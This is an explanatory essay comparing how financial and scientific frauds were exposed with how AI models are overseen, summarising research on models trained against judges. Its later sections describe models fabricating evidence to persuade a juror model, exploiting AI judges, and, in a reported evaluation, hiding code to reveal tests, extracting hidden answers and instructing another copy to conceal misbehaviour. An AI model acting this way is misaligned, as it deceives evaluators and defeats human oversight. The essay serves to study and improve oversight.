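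Theranos and Madoff's firm fit this description. At Theranos, Holmes held almost all the votes and recruited a famous board. Wirecard fits if the prosecutors are right about Braun, who denies the charges. Schön does not fit, because he was an employee who controlled neither Bell Labs nor the journals. He was able to deceive both by controlling only the measurements.

In his book *Lying for Money* (2018), the economist Dan Davies treats control fraud as one of four basic types of fraud, along with counterfeiting, market crimes and the "long firm", in which a business builds up credit and disappears without paying. His main point is that checking costs money, so anyone who designs a system of checks has to choose what to check and take everything else on trust. According to *Some Thoughts on Davies’ “Lying for Money” (2018)*, a review on the blog Book and Sword, people pay for audits and reference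 checks every day but are cheated only occasionally, so they gradually check less.

Some simple arithmetic shows where this habit goes wrong. Suppose p is the chance of fraud, d is the chance that a check would catch it, and L is the loss that catching it would prevent. The check is worth making if it costs less than

p × d × L.

If the chance of fraud (p) is 1% and the chance that a check catches it (d) is 50%, a check on a $100,000 contract is worth up to $500, so a company may reasonably skip it. At the same rates, a check on a $175 million purchase like JPMorgan's is worth up to $875,000, far more than it costs to send 200 emails.

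Davies thinks trust is generally a good thing even though it makes fraud easier, according to *Cheating in science, sports, journalism, business, and art* (2023). Tighter checks may also move fraud elsewhere. *Your Book Review*, a review of Davies's book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of medicines. Many countries require a serial number on every packet and a record of each sale along the supply chain, but most counterfeit medicines in rich countries now reach buyers outside that chain.

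His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. The Book and Sword review criticizes him for telling stories without formal citations and encouraging readers not to worry about the details, which is out of place in a book about fraud.

### Outmatched experts or missing checks

People who study these cases disagree about how much to blame the overseers. Capital Allocators' *You Won't Detect the Next Fraud*, an essay by a professional investor, argues that the deceiver will nearly always win. The investor Michael Price, who had owned shares in the fraudulent appliance maker Sunbeam, told the essay's author that analysts spend 99% of their time on the merits of an investment and 1% on whether it is real, while a fraudster spends 100% of his time staying ahead of them.

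The author had backed a firm run by Sam Barai, a hedge fund manager. He could see all of Barai's trades but could not work out how Barai made them so well. A court later convicted Barai of insider trading. Confirming the trades with an independent party would not have exposed the fraud, because the trades were real and only the source of the information was illegal.

Of the seven cases, Bre-X and Schön support this view best. Strathcona's experts had never heard of salting on such a scale, and Schön's graphs satisfied referees who knew the subject as well as anyone. Wirecard's records of more than 200 million card payments also matched its partners' statements almost exactly.

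The opposing view is that somebody could have caught most of these frauds with an elementary check. *On Financial Fraud* (2018), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes an article arguing that fraudsters exploit weaknesses in the audit process, that people give those of high status the benefit of the doubt, and that many famous frauds could have ended very early. In the best examples, the SEC never made its request to the DTC, EY did not send a letter to the Singapore bank, and Walgreens went without the 50-patient comparison, although none of these checks needed unusual skill.

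A check may look elementary only because everyone now knows where the lie was. INTHEBLACK, the magazine of the accountants' body CPA Australia, reports a similar point from Davies, that frauds could often be caught very early if someone checked all the facts, but nobody does because the job is too big. This is a fair defence of JPMorgan, since buyers don't normally test a start-up's customer list by emailing it, but a poor one at Bre-X and Wirecard, where the missing check was an ordinary one.

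Most of the deceivers faced more than one overseer, so we can compare how different overseers responded. Google Ventures declined to invest in Theranos, and several private firms stayed away from Madoff even though they had no power to demand his records. KPMG saw roughly the same kind of evidence at Wirecard that EY had been accepting for years. Each deceiver was equally skilled whoever the overseer was, so differences between the overseers must explain much of the difference in outcome. But some of the firms that stayed away may turn down a lot of investments, including good ones, and nobody has counted the honest managers they rejected.

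Both views are partly right. The deceivers prepared very well for the checks they expected, so a more careful reading of the same documents would often have missed the fraud. They were much less prepared for someone who asked the bank, drilled another hole or tried to use the product. Capital Allocators concedes that by the end, a standard review should have noticed Madoff's obscure accountant and invented statements. It still advises investors against raising the share of their time spent on fraud from 1% to 5%. That may be good advice if they would spend the extra time rereading documents, but a letter to a custodian takes much less than 4% of an analyst's year.

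### Who exposed 216 alleged frauds

Seven famous cases are too few to show who usually uncovers a fraud. Dyck and colleagues started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed against companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept cases against American companies with more than $750 million in assets and removed those that courts dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. Further filters left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, because the companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing.

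They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who started the exposure. In roughly 30% of the cases, the company's own board or managers did, usually after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. The table covers the remaining 152 cases. The figure for analysts comes from subtraction, and other parties account for the last 5% or so.

| Who first exposed the alleged fraud | Share of 152 cases |
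|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

No group dominates. The auditors and the SEC, which have a formal duty to protect investors from false accounts, together account for less than a fifth of cases. Weighting the cases by the size of fines and settlements raises the journalists' share to about 24%, probably because exposing a large company does more for a reporter's career.

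These shares depend on judgments about who exposed each fraud first. Dyck and colleagues credited Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, because the paper's reporting had already started the process. They credited short sellers with any case in which short interest was unusually high in the three months before the news broke, which may overstate their role.

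Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by who comes across the information and who gains from revealing it. Employees often learn of a fraud through their work, but exposing it usually harms them. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, so rewards are much more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. The share of frivolous lawsuits was lower in health care, so the rewards did not obviously encourage false claims.

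After Congress tightened the rules in 2002, the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%. Several reforms came at once and the period studied afterwards was short, so it is unclear which of them mattered or whether the change lasted. The employees' share fell from 18% to 13%, although the new law was supposed to protect them.

A much larger and more recent sample comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest "Report to the Nations", covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common source. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips led to about 24% of all discoveries. External audits led to only about 2%.

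But the sample is very different. ACFE asked its members to describe the largest case they had investigated in which someone defrauded their own employer. The investigation had to be complete, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who did it. Madoff's fraud would not qualify, because he defrauded his clients, and neither would Bre-X, where nobody established who salted the samples. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false accounts. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months.

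In most of these cases the overseer was the employer, who could inspect the records, move staff around and question suspects. Frauds by owners and executives are more like the famous cases. They lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees. This is consistent with Black's argument that the people in charge can hide a fraud for longer, although executives also have access to more money.

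In both samples, people who worked near a fraud often exposed it, and outside auditors seldom did. Neither sample shows how many frauds were never exposed.

### An estimate of the frauds that nobody catches

Arthur Andersen's collapse allowed a rough estimate of how common corporate fraud is. About a fifth of large listed American companies used Andersen in 2001. After Enron failed, all of them needed a new auditor, and investors, reporters and short sellers examined them closely because they had shared Enron's auditor. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared these companies with the clients of other auditors.

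The method needs two assumptions. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients must have been as likely as other companies to commit fraud, and afterwards, the extra scrutiny must have exposed all the fraud among them. The share of frauds that normally comes to light is then

(rate of exposed fraud among other companies) / (rate of exposed fraud among former Andersen clients).

Suppose that 6% of companies in each group were committing fraud. If the scrutiny exposed all of the fraud at the former Andersen clients, 6% of them would be caught. If 2% of the other companies were caught, ordinary oversight detected one-third of the fraudulent companies in that group.

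The comparison covered frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The case counts in the table are derived from the published totals and ratios.

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Share normally caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Accounting corrections, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
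| All securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues put most weight on the first two rows because a new auditor is most likely to find those types of fraud. Combining them gives a best estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). Some rows include very few cases. For example, if two of the seven frauds in the first row had stayed hidden, its share would have been 0.41.

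In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are detected, gives a true rate of about 10%, or 7% to 14% with the confidence interval. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that earlier research had put the rate between 10% and 18%. But the 3.4% is based on lawsuits of every kind, while the 0.33 comes from accounting cases. Using the detection rate for lawsuits, 0.47, gives about 7%.

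Errors in the two assumptions would bias the estimate in opposite directions. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the true share that goes uncaught is even larger, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their estimate of hidden fraud a lower bound. If Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud than other companies, the share is smaller. For example, if they had committed fraud 1.5 times as often, the estimated share uncaught would fall from 67% to 50%.

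Dyck and colleagues tested whether Andersen's clients were more fraudulent than other companies. The clients looked no more fraudulent on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, and the two groups had similar rates of exposed misconduct between 2004 and 2006. These are good tests, but they can detect only dishonesty that leaves a trace in published accounts or comes to light. New auditors also had a reason to correct doubtful figures that they could blame on Andersen, and these corrections would make ordinary oversight look worse than it was.

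The 10% figure is for securities fraud, which here includes misleading omissions. Sotheby's, for example, did not tell shareholders that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with a rival auction house. The figure therefore does not mean that one large company in ten resembled Wirecard.

### Lessons from frauds that came to light

If about two-thirds of frauds stay hidden, the known ones may be a misleading sample. Suppose that 50 frauds need several participants and 50 need only one. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second are exposed, the public record will contain 30 frauds with several participants and five with one. A reader of that record would conclude that 86% of frauds involve several people, any of whom might talk, when the true figure is 50%.

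The record also omits oversight that worked. An auditor who refuses to accept a doubtful balance in the first year may stop a fraud before it grows into a scandal. Famous cases therefore make overseers look worse than they are on average, and probably make deceivers look less careful than they are, because the deceivers who were never caught are missing.

This selection weakens some explanations of the seven cases more than others. Nearly every listed company pays its auditor, and most of these companies are honest, so the fact that Enron and Wirecard paid theirs is weak evidence that payment was why the auditors were convinced. A proper test would compare how overseers treated fraudulent and honest companies before anyone knew which was which. Comparing EY and KPMG at Wirecard comes closer to this because both judged the same company, but EY started before the accusations and KPMG started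 after them.

Studying Andersen's former clients avoids part of the problem, because they came under scrutiny as a group and not because of anything in their own accounts. But the estimate covers large American companies around 2001, so it can't be applied to physics papers, gold deposits or start-ups' customer lists, where the share of frauds that go undetected could be much higher or lower.

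## AI models trained against a judge: when convincing and correct come apart

Fraud requires intent to deceive, but training an AI model against a judge can reinforce convincing errors without anyone intending it. A convincing wrong answer may therefore be an honest mistake, an error that training reinforced, or a deliberate deception.

An honest mistake is one that the model would make no matter who was judging, such as misreading a passage. Selection happens when, because of training, wrong answers that the judge accepts become more common and those it catches become rarer. This can happen even if the model can't tell that any of them are wrong. Intent requires that the model can tell a claim is false and makes it because the judge is likely to accept it.

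Selection is easy to simulate. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Another 50% are wrong in a way the judge usually notices, and it accepts 20% of those. The remaining 20% are wrong but convincing, and it accepts 70% of those. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

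| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 34% |
| 1 | 53% | 49% |
| 2 | 67% | 62% |
| 3 | 75% | 67% |

The model gets much better, and its remaining errors get much harder to catch. If it could not produce correct answers at all, perhaps because it lacked the necessary information, the last column would be the same, but training would improve only its ability to convince. Real training is more gradual and can produce new kinds of answers, so only experiments can show which case is typical.

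### The 2024 experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict human ratings, then use it as the judge during training.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

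For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
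|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly rose in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. Carelessness can't explain it either, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540).

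The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote, while the untrained model's incorrect programs typically failed the first. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but not the untrained model's, which passed 58.3%.

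Wen and colleagues also trained a model on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, but not that ordinary training uses rewards this flawed.

### A flaw in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment but ended up disputing it. They noticed that their retrained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and never gave the reward model the passages. When they asked another AI model to check the shortened passages, it judged that about 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable.

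If a model cannot know the answer and the reward model grading it cannot check the answer, the model can raise its reward only by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the passage, switched to a newer model that could read texts of that length, and made some smaller changes. When they trained against the general reward model again, accuracy rose from 49%, about chance with two options, to 72%.

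This undermines the main result for the passages but doesn't fully explain it. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, the new model's accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not come back. The newer model or one of the smaller changes must have mattered too. The researchers could do only a few runs and did not separate these causes.

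They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they reran only one of the three settings. The code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. Nobody has shown that fixing these flaws would remove the effect, so the programming result is weaker than it first appeared but still stands.

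According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators often cannot check everything. That is a fair reason to keep the passage from the reward model but a poor reason to keep it from the model answering the question, because any developer who wanted correct answers would supply the text. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on their users' reactions. They dispute how large the effect is in ordinary training, and we can no longer use the 2024 figures to determine that.

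### AI judges and plausible explanations

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI model as the judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 such judges images, including medical scans and charts, each with a question and a proposed answer. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. Each judge saw every answer both alone and with an explanation that supported it.

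The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, and 29.7% when they saw an ordinary one. Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques had almost the same effect (29.9%), so an answering model would not need special rhetoric to get more wrong answers accepted. Even among wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", 36% to 39% were accepted when they came with a plausible explanation.

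The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong (d′) from its general willingness to accept (c). If R is the share of wrong answers it rejects, Q is the share of correct answers it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then

d′ = z(R) − z(Q) and c = ½ [z(R) + z(Q)].

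With the average rates in these formulas, d′ barely changes, from 0.54 without explanations to 0.61 with them. But c falls from −0.46 to −0.84, and a lower value means a more lenient judge. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they analyzed each judge separately. The explanations mostly lowered the judges' standards rather than confusing them.

Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3%, because accepting more correct answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. This offset depends on about half the answers being correct. If 90 of every 100 answers were wrong, the same acceptance rates would give about 46 correct verdicts without explanations and 35 with them. A developer who tested a judge on a balanced set of answers could easily miss the problem.

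Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the pattern and rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Luna also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it became more lenient on a separate set of images, so its resistance may not be general. On average, the judges could answer only 52% of the questions themselves. A stronger judge might do better, although persuasive explanations also caused errors on easy questions that judges could answer on their own.

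Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, found a similar weakness in mathematics, where wording should make no difference. They added persuasive sentences to incorrect solutions and left the mathematics unchanged. All 14 judges they tested were susceptible, and average scores rose by up to 8%. In one of the largest cases, the average rose from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. Larger models were not much less susceptible, and warning the judges helped only partly. The rises are fairly small, but a wrong solution that already scores close to 4 may need only a small rise to be accepted.

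How the overseer presents the question also matters. Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were more likely to adopt a rival answer when a user raised it as an objection than when the models compared the two answers side by side. They were also more likely to give way when the objection included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. Some of these changes were improvements, because the rival answer was often correct.

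None of these three experiments trained a model to exploit its judge. They measured weaknesses that training could find.

### Training a model only to persuade

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models against a judge using a reward that did not depend on truth. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and could use only evidence from a fixed list. A larger model played a juror and gave its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small amount for using the right format.

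Wei and colleagues trained prosecutor models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. The juror hardest to persuade started at a 10% probability of conviction. Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised this by 49 percentage points and the larger by 37. After 100 steps of training, both raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90.

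The prosecutors became more persuasive partly by making things up. Against this juror, the number of invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per case to more than six. Across the experiments, the number of different misaligned strategies per case, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressuring the juror to change its mind, rose by more than 25%. The prosecutors also invented more in two unrelated settings they hadn't been trained on, persuading someone to view a house and giving nutrition advice.

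Logical argument, like fabrication, was associated with larger shifts in the juror's view, but the prosecutor received the same reward for a given shift whichever method it used.

Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies:

- Telling the prosecutor which strategies were unacceptable, or first training it on clean examples, helped initially. The effect faded as training for persuasion went on.
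- Teaching the prosecutor to recognise invented evidence made it almost perfect at the task, but left its number of misaligned strategies almost unchanged.
- Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each misaligned strategy reduced them by 55% to 72%. The penalised prosecutors improved their persuasiveness by only 26% to 49%, while training for persuasion alone had improved it by about 75% and 130%.

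Combining the penalty with guidance and clean examples from a stronger model gave the best results. These figures need some caution, because the same AI model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the remaining misaligned strategies. A prosecutor would also have looked better behaved if it had learned to word its fabrications so that this model missed them. The penalties worked better against pressure than against distortion, which an auditor may find harder to notice.

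A persuader can also mislead without stating anything false. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to make small models better at choosing which information to reveal to another model. They drew on a theory by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, whose best-known example also involves a prosecutor. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor commissions a test that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It flags

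30% + (3/7) × 70% = 60%

of all defendants, and half of those are guilty, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. The prosecutor has reported every result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how the test works. An audit that looked only for false statements would find nothing wrong.

### Whether the model can tell

The rise in invented evidence does not by itself show intent to deceive, so Wei and colleagues asked the trained prosecutor models whether each claim they had invented was a true fact about the case. If a model answers "false", it was able to recognise the invention, so making the claim anyway looks more like deception, whereas a model that answers "true" has probably confused itself.

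The inventions became more obvious as training went on, but the models became worse at recognising them, especially when asked mid-trial, as prosecutor. Training therefore seems to have made the models more prone to inventing things and less aware of doing so. Even a model that answers "false" when asked directly about a claim may not have intended to deceive, since it might never have considered whether the claim was true while arguing.

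Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a hidden trigger appeared, and could identify those programs almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own model, whose misleading answers nobody had intended, and the detector did little better than guessing. A detector that looks for signs of deception may find nothing in a model that has no representation of deceiving anyone.

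Some researchers call this state "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that models became systematically more indifferent to truth after RLHF. *The Polite Liar* (2025) goes too far in arguing that human approval gives training no push towards truth. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing passages, a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences raised accuracy by 23 points. People often prefer a correct answer when they, or the model standing in for them, can tell which one it is.

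Over time, selection might also produce something closer to an intent to deceive. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model to contradict its own beliefs can make it misaligned. The experiment used answers that state false outcomes as plain fact, and a control set with true outcomes. If this holds more widely, a judge that keeps rewarding claims the model can recognise as false could change the model's behaviour beyond those claims.

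In these experiments, supplying information and penalising bad methods both helped with prevention. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) proposes using debate when training with AI judges.

### A score that depended on how the testers treated cheating

A model can also get past an automatic test, which can't be persuaded. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

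METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

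| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the testers leave those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so how the testers count cheating can change it a lot.

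None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, which may understate its ability. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones.

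These cases are more likely to be intentional than a wrong answer about a passage, because hiding code in a submission to expose a test takes several steps towards a goal. The goal may only have been a high score, though, and METR notes that the wording of a task can also affect how often models cheat. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, which are harder to explain by selection alone.

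METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because training might have taught them to avoid detection. Finding out whether the models had improved or had learned to hide their misbehaviour would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a test before release does not provide.

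## Which ways of exposing fraud carry over to AI oversight

Short sellers, records the deceiver could not write, odd patterns in reported figures, and inspectors with access to the files all helped expose frauds. Developers and outside evaluators can use a version of each on AI models. The evidence for these versions ranges from controlled experiments to promises companies made in autumn 2026.

### A rewarded opponent

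Debate gives one AI model a reason to find what is wrong with another's answer, as the chance of a falling share price does for a short seller. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for training models on tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. A model answers a question.
2. A second model with the same abilities argues against the answer, ideally by attacking its weakest part.
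3. The two take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

Suppose a tenant asks whether a 300-page contract lets her leave early. One model answers yes. The other quotes a clause on page 214 that forbids it, so the judge only has to read that clause. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side tends to win.

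A short seller who keeps her position loses money if the company turns out to be sound, but an AI debater in training is rewarded as soon as the judge believes it and keeps the reward even if it was wrong.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge tell right answers from wrong ones. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a copy of it, acting as the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the solver defends its answer and no critic replies. The gains in the table are on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last column comes from a review of verdicts that the judge got right.

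| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked the answer itself (without critic → with critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
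| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In those cases, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Letting the two sides reply to each other did not improve the results. In the last two rows, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. SEC staff made a similar mistake when they read Markopolos's complaint and never called the DTC.

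Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

Elasky and colleagues did not train their models on the judge's verdicts, so the models had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind did train a model on a judge's verdicts, using mathematics problems and a weaker judge that stayed fixed. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic, which was the same model in another role, received 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

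Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained fake remarks from the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain is small. Keeping that accuracy matters more, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

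The critic did not become honest, though. With no length limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques, so the researchers penalised it for exceeding a set limit, which was 150 words or fewer. They told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to criticise them anyway because that earned more reward. When the judge had to answer briefly and without reasoning first, the critic regularly made up quotations. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge, so replies may help more in training than they did in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

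The DeepMind researchers think a debater will probably exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. They could easily notice a critic that won nearly every time, but a developer might miss a subtler failure.

Neither experiment used human judges, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement on a little-known topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one statement, and chose again. The share of this group who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard from only one adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

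Guessing would have scored 50%, and much of the improvement only brought people up to that level. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and at those sizes the final 9-point gap between them could be chance. The rise within the debate group is firmer evidence, but more than four in ten people in that group still chose the false statement.

AI judges benefited less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this may be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and many of the AI judges probably already knew these facts.

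### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest side being able to point to the dishonest side's mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", one that both sides knew was wrong even though neither could find the error.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because there are none below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. They doubted that this example would fool a real judge, but they found subtler ones for all the physics questions they were studying.

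An honest debater who can't find the flaw in a long argument can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Chanos could bet against Enron partly because he could not follow its footnotes, but a judge who rejected every argument that was hard to follow would also reject many correct answers to hard questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as the main way the method could fail.

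Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust, meaning it stays correct unless it contains many flaws. Wirecard's claim to €1.9 billion was short because it rested on a handful of bank accounts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offered a method for robust arguments, but its guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

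In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a simpler method with a guarantee for each question. Suppose a model called Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some assumption, and lists 66 that do. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are wrong. Her opponent, Bob, does not need to know which ones. If he picks an entry at random for closer examination, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of hitting a wrong one. With ten random picks, his chance of hitting at least one is

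1 − 0.74^10 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

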